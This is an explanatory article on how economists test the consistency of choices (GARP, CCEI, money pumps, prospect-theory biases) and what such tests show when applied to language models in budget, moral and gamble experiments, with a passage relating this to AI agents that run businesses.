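# Economic Rationality of Language Models in Choice Experiments and in Running Businesses

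## What economists mean by rational choice and how they test it

Economists usually define rationality as consistency of choice. A rational chooser behaves as though it had ranked all its options and always took the highest-ranked one it could afford. Over several decades, economists have tested this in people, including children, and in monkeys, rats and pigeons. Since 2023 they have given the same tests to large language models, and many models have done well. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo divided budgets more consistently than people did. Yet firms that put later models in charge of real shops and cafés have often lost money. Whether these findings conflict depends on what the tests measure.

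### Utility, gambles and risk

A utility function assigns a number to every option, and the best option is the one with the highest number. Suppose a shopper's utility is the kilos of bread she gets multiplied by the kilos of cheese. Four kilos of each scores 16, while six of bread and two of cheese scores 12, so she chooses the first. Economists claim only that she chooses as if she did this multiplication, not that she actually does it.

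The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars. A chooser that maximized expected value would turn down a sure 49 dollars and toss the coin. Many people would take the 49, and economists do not count that as a mistake. They explain it with expected utility, which converts each payoff into utility before averaging. If the utility of money is its square root, 100 dollars gives 10, nothing gives 0, and the toss has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25 dollars. This chooser is risk averse because it prefers any sure sum above 25 dollars to a gamble whose expected value is 50 dollars. A chooser whose utility equals the amount of money is risk neutral.

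Chen and colleagues used a standard family of such functions, u(z) = z^ρ/ρ, where 1 − ρ measures relative risk aversion. This measure is 0 for a risk-neutral chooser and 0.5 for one with a square-root utility function. When it is 1, the function becomes the logarithm, so each doubling of the payoff adds the same amount of utility.

Experimenters turn this into a budget problem. The chooser divides 100 tokens between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. Suppose a token is worth one dollar in account A and two dollars in account B. The risk-neutral chooser puts everything in B, for 200 dollars or nothing. The square-root chooser puts two thirds of the tokens in B, and the logarithmic chooser puts half in each. All three answers are acceptable because the experimenter has not told anyone how much to dislike risk. The experimenter can only check whether a chooser's answers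 contradict each other.

### Revealed preference, GARP and the CCEI

Economists use revealed preference, a method Paul Samuelson pioneered in 1938, to infer what a chooser prefers from what it picks when it could have afforded other options. For example, a chooser might make two shopping trips, with 100 to spend on two goods each time. The goods cost 1 and 2 per unit on the first trip, and 2 and 1 on the second.

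| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | (20, 40) | 100 | 80 |
| (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 100 | 80 |

On the first trip the chooser could have had (40, 20) for 80 and kept 20 in its pocket, or spent the 20 on more of both goods. It paid 100 for (20, 40) instead, so it must like (20, 40) better. On the second trip it did the reverse. Both cannot be true of one set of tastes. (The chooser's trouble is that it buys more of whichever good is dearer.)

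The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of several choices. At choice t, the chooser faces prices p_t and buys bundle x_t. Any bundle x costs p_t·x at those prices. If p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, the chooser could have afforded x_s but bought x_t, which reveals a preference for x_t over x_s. GARP holds if, whenever a chain of one or more such preferences leads from x_t to x_s, x_t cost at least as much as x_s when the chooser bought x_s. The choices in the table violate GARP because one bundle cost only 80 when the chooser paid 100 for the other.

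What makes GARP more than a list of forbidden patterns is a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing, concave utility function fits every choice in it. (Concave means, roughly, that the chooser does not prefer extremes to mixtures.) Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the check that comes with the theorem: the data pass if there are numbers u_t, one utility level per choice, and positive numbers λ_t such that

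u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for every pair of choices.

For the two trips above, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. So no utility function fits these choices.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and one slip in 25 choices is enough to fail. Researchers therefore also report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1 for how close the choices come to passing. They multiply every budget by the same factor e, count a bundle as affordable only if it fits the reduced budget, and find the largest e that removes all contradictions. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 80 out of a budget of 100 on each trip. Once the budgets fall below 80, the rejected bundle is unaffordable on both trips, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.80. This means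 the chooser could have reached the same satisfaction with up to 20 percent less money.

A trader could profit from that waste. He buys (20, 40) for 80 at the second trip's prices and sells it to the chooser for 100 at the first trip's prices. He then makes the same profit on the other bundle, for a total of 40 on the chooser's spending of 200. Economists call this a money pump and use its size as an alternative score.

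The CCEI applies one factor to every budget, so a single severe contradiction determines the whole score, even if the other choices are consistent. Andrews also points out that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. In practice, the choice of index seems to matter little. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the GPT study, computed four indices for 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China. The indices ranked the customers in much the same order. The customers' average CCEI over 22 gambles of the two-account kind was 0.941, and 28 percent never contradicted themselves.

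### Would random choices pass?

A high score means little if almost anyone would get it. If prices stay the same and the budget rises from 100 to 200, one budget line lies wholly inside the other, and no pair of choices along them can contradict each other. Even the two crossing budgets in the table are a weak test. The choices contradict each other only if each falls on the part of its line that lies inside the other budget, which is a third of the line. Someone who picked a random point on each line would fail only one time in nine.

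A test's ability to catch irrational choosers, which economists call its power, rises quickly with the number of budgets. Each new choice can conflict with any earlier one, and 25 choices make 300 pairs. The usual way to measure power, from a 1987 paper by Stephen Bronars, is to simulate choosers that pick uniformly at random along each budget line and count how many violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, about sharing money with another person, 75 percent of random choosers violated GARP, so a quarter would have passed as rational. In the other, about gambles, 91 percent violated it. In the 25-task design that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 99.9 percent of random choosers failed.

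The same simulations show why a CCEI should be compared with the average score of random choosers in the same experiment. That average was 0.88 in the sharing experiment and 0.82 in the gambling one, so a score as high as 0.88 in the sharing experiment is no better than choosing at random.

Andreoni and colleagues point out that Bronars' method uses uniformly random choosers, whereas real choosers who fail to maximize anything are seldom uniformly random. Their choices cluster, and if the clusters are far from where the budget lines cross, the test will miss them even though it catches nearly every random chooser. Andreoni and colleagues propose building synthetic choosers by randomly combining different real subjects' choices, then counting how many fail the test.

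### An equal split passes every time

A chooser that spends half its money on each good, whatever the prices, buys (50, 25) and then (25, 50) on the two trips above. Each bundle would have cost 125 on the other trip, which is more than the budget of 100, so the choices don't contradict each other. The same holds for any set of budgets, because an equal split always gives the largest possible product of the two quantities. If the chooser spends s on the first good and 100 − s on the second, the product s × (100 − s) is largest at s = 50. The quantities are these amounts divided by the prices, which are constant within a trip, so their product is also largest at s = 50. This product is the bread-and-cheese shopper's utility function, which belongs to a family economists call Cobb-Douglas. The equal splitter fits it exactly and scores a CCEI of 1.

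A chooser dividing 100 points between two goods can pass this test by answering "50 and 50" each time, without calculating anything or reading the prices. The test's high power does not rule this out, because the 99.9 percent figure applies to random choosers, and an equal splitter does not choose randomly. Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5-Turbo buys relatively less of a good as its relative price rises. An equal splitter would score perfectly on that check too, because the quantities it buys move in exact inverse proportion to prices.

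People do use such rules. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) gave subjects portfolio problems and, for the last ten, let them choose between deciding case by case and writing a simple investment rule to decide for them. Two thirds chose the rule. Only 28 percent of the rules they wrote matched a simple utility function. Putting the whole budget into the cheapest asset is consistent with maximizing expected value, and putting the same share into each asset is consistent with maximizing logarithmic utility.

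Their more useful point is that a perfect score on one kind of question gives little basis for predicting choices on another if the chooser is following a rule that suits the first kind. For example, someone might buy equal quantities of every asset when prices are close together but only the cheapest one when prices are far apart. A researcher who saw only the first set of choices would infer infinite risk aversion, and one who saw only the second would infer no risk aversion. Each utility function would fit its own data perfectly but fail to predict the other set.

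### Consistency, optimality and profit

Consistency is a weak standard because it requires only that some utility function fit the choices, even an unreasonable one. Andreoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which even very drunk subjects made choices fairly consistent with revealed preference. A chooser that puts all its tokens in account A in every problem satisfies GARP with a CCEI of 1. When a token is worth one dollar in A and two in B, this chooser ends up with 100 dollars or nothing, although it could have had 200 dollars or nothing at the same odds. No degree of risk aversion can justify that choice. Economists have stricter tests that detect such mistakes and distinguish among people who pass the consistency test. In data from three large experiments, Echenique, Imai and Saito found many subjects whose choices fit some utility function but did not fit expected utility.

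Optimality is a different standard from consistency. An action is optimal if it is the best one available for a given goal, so someone has to supply the goal. Profit is the money left after all costs. A choice can be consistent without being optimal, and optimal without making a profit. Suppose a small shop buys cans of drink for 1 dollar each. It sells 100 a week at 2 dollars, 70 at 3 dollars and 40 at 4 dollars, which leaves 100, 140 and 120 dollars after paying for the cans. A manager who always doubles the cost charges 2 dollars every week. He is consistent, but he makes 40 dollars a week less than he would at 3 dollars. (Halevy and Mayraz mention this kind of cost-plus pricing as a rule a manager may use to avoid working out the demand for a product.) If the owner wanted as many customers as possible, though, 2 dollars would be the optimal price of the three. And if the rent is 150 dollars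 a week, the shop loses 10 dollars a week even at 3 dollars a can.

A model can therefore choose consistently and still lose money, so a loss doesn't prove that its choices were irrational. Andrews favours using GARP to evaluate and train language models, but he acknowledges that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who choose consistently in a test also show good judgment elsewhere. Several studies have linked higher consistency scores to education, income and wealth. But in the supermarket study, Chen and colleagues compared each customer's score in the gambling experiment with a score computed from the same customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months, and found no correlation on any index they used. A test that distinguishes approximate utility maximizers from random choosers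 classified 77 percent of participants as maximizers in the experiment but only 23 percent in the supermarket. Part of this mismatch is due to measurement, because the researchers had to reconstruct shoppers' budgets from till records, and tastes shift with the season and the time of day. Still, consistency scores did correlate moderately between gambles and money-sharing tasks that used the same on-screen budget format. Much of what these tests measure therefore seems to be skill at, or a habit of, answering that type of question. There is no obvious reason to expect language models to transfer such a skill to other settings more readily than people do.

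### Language models as subjects and as agents

Researchers test a language model by writing the experiment as text. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues first used a system prompt, or standing instruction, to tell GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. They then explained the format and asked the model to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, with different prices stated each time. Those 25 answers produce one CCEI and count as one subject. The researchers repeated the procedure 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, for a total of 10,000 decisions. The pairs were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They also asked test questions to check that the model interpreted the rules correctly.

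A model's answers can vary between runs because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At temperature 0, the model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time. Chen and colleagues used 0 as their baseline and repeated the experiment at 0.5 and 1. A hundred runs are closer to one person taking the test a hundred times than to a hundred people taking it once, so the spread between runs shows how steady that one model is under that one prompt. Andrews suggests keeping the model in a single role within each batch of questions, since answers given as a grocery shopper need not agree with answers given as a pension investor.

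Tests of this type cover only preferences. Running a business also requires forming beliefs, for instance about demand, and combining them with preferences to make decisions. A revealed preference test can assess both together by checking whether a set of portfolio choices fits a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of nobody who had run this test on a language model.

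An agent is a language model that acts on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal, over many steps and through tools such as email, ordering and pricing systems. Economists and computer scientists use some of the same words with different meanings, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists "agent", "model" and "policy" among the terms that cause confusion. To computer scientists, a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. An agent works in a loop. Software passes the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as an order for 200 cans. The software carries it out, adds the result to the record and passes everything back to the model.

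In the budget experiment, each task starts with 100 points, and the prompt states every price. An agent running a business has less cash on Tuesday if it orders 200 cans on Monday, and it has to find out what sells and at what price. Researchers cannot easily apply GARP to its choices because they rarely know which other bundles it could have afforded. They mostly look at how much money it has at the end.

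## Budget experiments: do a model's choices fit any utility function?

Chen and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2023, testing only GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the scores are out of date. But later researchers have reused the design, and its details show that a model may need to do very little to get a near-perfect score.

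### GPT-3.5-Turbo and 347 Americans

In each round, Chen and colleagues told the model what a point would earn in each of the two accounts, such as 0.8 dollars in one and 0.2 in the other. They gave nearly the same instructions to a comparison group of 347 people from a representative US sample, and paid one in 30 of them according to one of their decisions. They also tested two variants on both the model and the people. The first reworded the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" but left the budgets unchanged. In the second, participants chose from 11 allocations on the budget line instead of dividing the points freely.

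| Domain | Model runs without a contradiction, of 100 | Model's mean CCEI | People's mean CCEI | Model, prices reworded | Model, menu of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

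In the standard version, the model outscored people in all four domains and responded to prices more consistently. The rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity is −1 if a chooser always buys relatively less of a good as its relative price rises. It was between −0.95 and −0.99 for the model and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

Most of this disappeared in the two variants. The model's score fell by about 0.15 in each, while people's scores fell by about 0.03 on average with the rewording and hardly changed with the menu. With reworded prices, the model scored 0.698 in the sharing task, slightly below the average of about 0.72 for random choices on budgets of this kind. Its price correlation there became positive, at 0.27, meaning it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. Neither a higher temperature nor telling the model to act as a person of a given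 sex, age, schooling or ethnicity changed the scores, although the higher temperature raised the share of unusable replies to nearly one in ten.

### The tastes behind the scores

Chen and colleagues then estimated the utility function that best fitted the choices in each domain, leaving out any human or model with a CCEI below 0.95. The function has two parameters. The weight α is how much the chooser cares about the first item, which is the better outcome of the gamble, money today, money for oneself, or meat, depending on the domain. The curvature ρ is 1 for a chooser that puts the whole budget where the return is highest, and lower for one that evens out the amounts of the two items.

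| Domain | α, model | α, people | ρ, model | ρ, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Sharing | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Chen and colleagues read these as preferences that differ a little from human ones and vary much less from run to run. But the model's results are nearly the same in all four rows. People's results differ across the four, and there is no obvious reason why a taste for meat over tomatoes should match an attitude to risk or to strangers.

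A chooser with both numbers at 0.5 splits its points in the ratio of the two returns printed in the prompt. Let M and N be the returns on a point in the two accounts, and let s be the number of points it puts in the first. It picks s to maximize √(M·s) + √(N·(100 − s)), and the maximum lies where s/(100 − s) = M/N. When Chen and colleagues asked the model in a warm-up question how it would share points worth 0.8 dollars to itself and 0.2 dollars to someone else, it answered 80 and 20. A habit of copying the ratio would produce all four rows of the table and a CCEI of 1, with no tastes involved. This habit and a square-root utility function lead to the same choices, so choices alone can't distinguish them.

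The reworded prices may help explain the low score. Returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point become 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, so the larger number now marks the worse deal. In the warm-up for the time task, the model put 75 of its 100 points on today's money when it saw 0.8 and 0.2. When it saw 1.25 and 5, it put only 40 on today's money and 60 on the account that paid a quarter as much per point. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model fell back on even splits, which are common in text, whenever the format was unfamiliar. That can't fully explain the low score, since a chooser that splits evenly every time scores 1. A chooser that always copies the ratio of the reworded prices also scores 1, because it ends up with equal quantities of both goods. To score as low as it did, the model must have changed how it divided the points from one round to the next.

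The hundred runs also hardly differed from each other. Chen and colleagues applied the check that Andreoni and colleagues recommend, which combines choices from different subjects into synthetic choosers. These synthetic choosers violated GARP at least 95 percent of the time in every domain when built from people, but only 8 to 26 percent of the time when built from model runs.

### Newer models, and moral questions

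Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), including two of the 2023 team, repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) both averaged 1.000 on risk, and averaged 0.994 and 0.999 respectively on sharing. Two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.953 and 0.980 on risk, about as well as people do. Menus of fixed options lowered only the smaller models' scores. Nearly every run of the larger models was perfect, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

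The same team also had the models play classic games, and their choices again suggest simple rules. When asked to divide 100 dollars with a stranger, GPT-4o kept exactly 50 in all 100 runs. DeepSeek-V3 put exactly half its money into a common pot every time. It also opened half the boxes in a game where each box opened adds to the winnings, but one of the 100 boxes wipes them out. Opening half maximizes expected value in that game, so this result alone could suggest that the model calculated the best choice, when it may simply have picked half.

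*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) applied a harder version of the budget test to moral questions, using 39 models in October 2024. Each model rated five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. To turn ratings into budget choices, each round started from a corner of the scale, such as five zeros, and gave the model 12 units to spend on moving away from it. A one-point move cost 2 units on one of the statements and 1 unit on each of the others. Combining 32 corners with five price lists gave 160 rounds. In each round, the model chose from 100 combinations of ratings, drawn at random from those that used up the budget.

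Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash (an experimental version) and Claude 3 Sonnet, beat 99 percent of the random choosers, and five more beat 95 percent. Seror concludes that at least one model from every major provider acted as if it had roughly stable moral preferences. That is a generous reading. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have beaten 95 percent by luck, so seven is more than expected by chance, but some of the seven may well be flukes. Thirty of the 39 did not beat even 90 percent of the random choosers, and several models answered "Option 1" every time. One of the seven that beat 95 percent was Llama 3.2-1B, a tiny model, while many larger models did not.

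The raw scores were also low, with a minimum of 0.333 among the seven. Seror points out that a random menu often omits the answer a consistent chooser would want, which forces the chooser into contradictions. For the same reason, the 0.333 is not comparable to the 0.998 from the asset task. Seror's fitted "ideal" answers all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale. Llama 3.2-1B had strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely, yet its fitted ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests self-censorship as the explanation, but noise seems at least as likely, because a chooser with hardly any views would also have fitted ideals near the middle.

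### A richer test, and a training penalty

In a February 2026 paper, revised that August, Andrews proposed using such tests routinely to evaluate and train models. He accepts that the 2023 test was strong enough for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He expects more from richer settings, since a model will answer thousands of questions, while a person tires after fifty. He ran no models, so the paper has no scores or training results.

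The routine generates budget problems, collects the model's answers, and computes a penalty of 1 − CCEI. The two shopping trips described earlier had a CCEI of 0.80, so their penalty would be 0.20. Training would then push the model towards a smaller penalty, alongside whatever else it is learning. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. The penalty also changes smoothly as the allocations change, so it reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Andrews would describe each budget in several wordings and count contradictions between the answers as violations, which would catch GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure on reworded prices.

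The penalty would not catch a model that answers "50 and 50" to everything, because that model's penalty is already zero. If training rewarded only consistency, always giving that answer would be the easiest rule to learn. Andrews says the penalty should only supplement other training signals.

The closest thing to a trial is *GARP-EFM* (2026), by Aguiar and Kashaev, who trained a forecasting model on artificial shopping histories that satisfy GARP. Andrews reports that the model then predicted real consumers' choices much better. This doesn't show whether a language model trained this way would make better choices itself.

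Whether extra goods make the test harder depends on the number of budgets. With two goods, any chain of contradictory choices contains two that contradict each other directly, so a test needs at least three goods to catch contradictions that appear only across three or more choices. But *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that if the number of budgets stays fixed while goods are added, the share of possible answers that violate GARP shrinks exponentially. Most ways of dividing money among many goods spread it thinly, and thinly spread bundles seldom reveal a preference for one over another. To make the test harder, extra goods therefore have to come with extra budgets. Having many budgets does seem to make GARP hard to satisfy. In the human data that Aguiar and Kashaev used, with 50 budgets each, only 20 of 154 people satisfied it.

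Andrews's most demanding test also covers beliefs. Suppose a model has 100 to spend each time on two kinds of ticket, one that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry.

| Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 60 |

These choices satisfy GARP. At the first prices the second bundle would have cost 140, which was over budget, so the model never turned it down. But in the first row the model bought more rain tickets than dry ones at twice the price, which makes sense for a risk-averse chooser only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second row it bought more dry tickets at equal prices, so dry weather must be at least as likely as rain, and no single forecast fits both rows. Echenique and Saito worked out the general form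 of this check in 2015, and Andrews adds a score that works like the CCEI. The score is found by treating increasingly different payoffs as equal until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens once 40 and 60 count as equal, so the score is 40/60, or about 0.67, and the penalty is about 0.33.

### What a high CCEI leaves open

A model could pass this check too and still treat rain as certain every day, because the test compares its choices only with each other, not with the actual weather.

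A high CCEI also does not mean that a model gets the most out of its budget. In the 2023 time task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher CCEI than the human subjects. But suppose each of 100 points earns 50 cents today or a dollar in a month. The utility function fitted to the human choices implies putting all the points on next month, which earns 100 dollars. The one fitted to GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices implies putting about 36 points on today and 64 on next month, which earns 18 dollars now and 64 later. Anyone with some savings to live on in the meantime would do better to wait for the 100 dollars.

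In the sharing task, when a point is worth the same to both sides, the fitted utility functions predict that the model will give a stranger about 47 points out of 100 and that people will give about 18. Both ways of sharing are perfectly consistent, so the CCEI can't distinguish between them. But a shop owner who wanted a manager to make money for her would prefer one that didn't value a customer's dollar almost as highly as hers.

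### The money pump

Defenders of consistency tests reply that contradictory choices cost money whatever the goal is, because other people can exploit them. For example, an agent that orders drinks for a shop might spend 100 dollars on each of three trips, buying ten cases of a single drink each time.

| Trip | Cola, per case | Water, per case | Juice, per case | Bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
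| 1 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 10 cola |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 10 water |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 juice |

On the first trip the agent bought cola when it could have had ten cases of water and 10 dollars in change. On the second it bought water instead of juice and 10 dollars, and on the third it bought juice instead of cola and 10 dollars. Any two of these choices are consistent with each other, but all three together are contradictory, with a CCEI of 0.90.

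Suppose a trader meets the agent when it holds ten cases of water and 100 dollars. He offers ten cases of cola for the water plus 9 dollars. Going by its past choices, the agent should accept, since it has already given up more than 9 dollars to have cola instead of water. Next he offers juice for the cola plus 9 dollars, and then water for the juice plus 9 dollars. After these three trades, the agent has its ten cases of water back but only 73 dollars, and after two more rounds it has 19 dollars.

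Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in the same way. If a model gives rain a 60 percent chance and dry weather a 60 percent chance too, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with each bet paying one dollar if it wins. He collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who found that contradictions of both kinds in language models can be exploited directly.

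The argument gives any owner whose goals take money a firm reason to want fewer contradictions in an agent's choices. But a trader can exploit the agent only if he knows its preference cycle and it keeps trading without noticing that its cash is running down. Consistency also protects against only this one way of losing money. An agent that consistently ordered ten cases of a drink nobody bought would lose money even though a trader couldn't exploit it.

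Most GPT-3.5-Turbo runs in the standard format contained no cycle, so a trader would have had little to exploit. A trader who could choose how to quote prices would have done better. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per dollar, 88 percent of the runs in the sharing task scored below 0.9.

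## Gambles, gain and loss framing, and other classic biases

GARP can show that choices are inconsistent, but it needs many of them. Psychologists who study gambles often need only two questions, worded so that the usual pair of answers contradicts expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known of these questions in 1979, along with prospect theory, their explanation for the answers people give. Researchers have since put such questions to dozens of language models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly pick the gamble with the higher expected value. Conversational models, which answer directly, are much less predictable, and a change of wording can reverse their choices.

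### Four ways people depart from expected utility

When people choose between $3,500 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $5,000, many take the sure sum, which may reflect risk aversion. But when both probabilities are divided by four, so the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $3,500 and a 20 percent chance of $5,000, many choose the chance at $5,000. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option still has the higher expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky called this extra attraction of a sure thing the certainty effect.

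Prospect theory explains the switch by probability weighting. People act as if each probability p were a different number, w(p). One common formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 means no distortion. With γ at 0.79, an 80 percent chance counts as about 73 percent, while a sure thing still counts as 100. The 20 and 25 percent chances count as about 24 and 29, so the 5,000 loses much less ground in the second choice. Very small chances grow the most, and one in a thousand counts as about four in a thousand. Kahneman and Tversky's question for this was whether people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 or a sure 5. Most took the long shot. When the same amounts were losses, most preferred to pay the 5, much as people buy insurance.

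Many people show loss aversion by refusing a coin toss that would lose them 5 dollars on heads and win them 6 on tails, even though it is worth 50 cents on average. In prospect theory, a gain of x has the value x^σ and a loss of x has the value −λx^σ, so λ measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Estimates of λ vary widely. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite estimates of 1.96 from a meta-analysis of 150 studies, 1.31 from another of 17 studies, and 1.07 from a re-analysis of the first meta-analysis, co-written by Yechiam, for gambles with gains and losses of equal size. A language model with a λ near 1 may therefore be more like people than the higher estimates suggest.

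A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are worded differently. In one of the 1979 questions, you have just received 1,000 and choose between a sure 500 more and a coin toss for 1,000 more or nothing. In a second version, you have received 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for sure and a coin toss to lose 1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a choice between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure sum in the first version and toss the coin in the second. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 version concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the first program, but many choose the gamble when the first program is described as one in which 400 people will die for certain.

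In both problems, the two options have the same expected value. A risk-neutral chooser is therefore indifferent between them and could choose differently under each wording without losing anything on average.

### Twenty models and 360 people

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States.

| Pair | First gamble | Second gamble | Expected values |
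| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues also turned every pair of gambles into losses, swapped the order of the options, and varied whether they asked for an explanation. Some versions stated the odds, and others showed lists of past payoffs. They asked each model 324 questions, ten times each. For every version, they recorded how often a chooser picked the first gamble. They then correlated these rates between models, people and a hypothetical risk-neutral chooser that always takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

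The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral chooser. The conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. Models in the same group correlated above 0.8 with each other, and models in different groups typically correlated at 0.6 or less. The order of the options often affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models.

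Neither group resembled people. The closest match was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42. People correlated only 0.14 with the risk-neutral chooser. Ge and colleagues attribute this to their having picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected utility.

Risk neutrality is a narrower standard than rationality in the economist's sense. A chooser with a square-root utility function would take the sure 3,500 in pair 2, since √3,500 is about 59 and 0.8 × √5,000 is about 57, but Ge and colleagues would count that choice against it. Their result shows that reasoning models behave as if they were calculating expected value. It doesn't show whether the other models were consistently risk-averse, though the sensitivity to order suggests that they mostly weren't.

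They also fitted prospect theory to each model's choices, but the fitted values are not very reliable. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the best estimate of σ was 0.87, which is outside its 95 percent interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate four parameters reliably, and Ge and colleagues advise caution for similar reasons.

### Mathematical training, or time to work it out?

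Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a family and size but differ in training, to find out what separates the groups. Qwen2.5-7B has general and mathematical versions, while Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have "instruct" and "thinking" versions. In all three pairs, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was much closer to the risk-neutral chooser when the odds were stated. Size mattered less than training. Larger models tended to be somewhat closer both to people and to the risk-neutral chooser, but the thinking version of Qwen3-30B was closer to both than Gemini 2.5 Flash was.

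Olmo's developers also release the model after each stage of training, so the stages could be compared. After the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, the thinking versions already chose almost like the risk-neutral chooser. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made no systematic difference when the odds were stated.

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key factor, but their account of Olmo complicates this. The instruct version of Olmo-3-7B was built from the thinking version after its first stage of training, so it had already been trained for mathematical reasoning, yet it still ended up among the conversational models. Perhaps the later training for direct answers undid the effect. Or perhaps the key factor is whether a model writes out the arithmetic before choosing, as reasoning models usually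 do. The paired models differ both in their training and in whether they write out the arithmetic, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

Ge and colleagues asked models to answer with only a letter, a letter and one sentence of explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models closer to risk-neutral choices. Asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less, and both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from risk neutrality. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed. These results are not decisive, because the instruction asked for the letter before the explanation, so a model that followed it literally chose before doing any mathematics. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the reverse order.

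### Stated odds and past results

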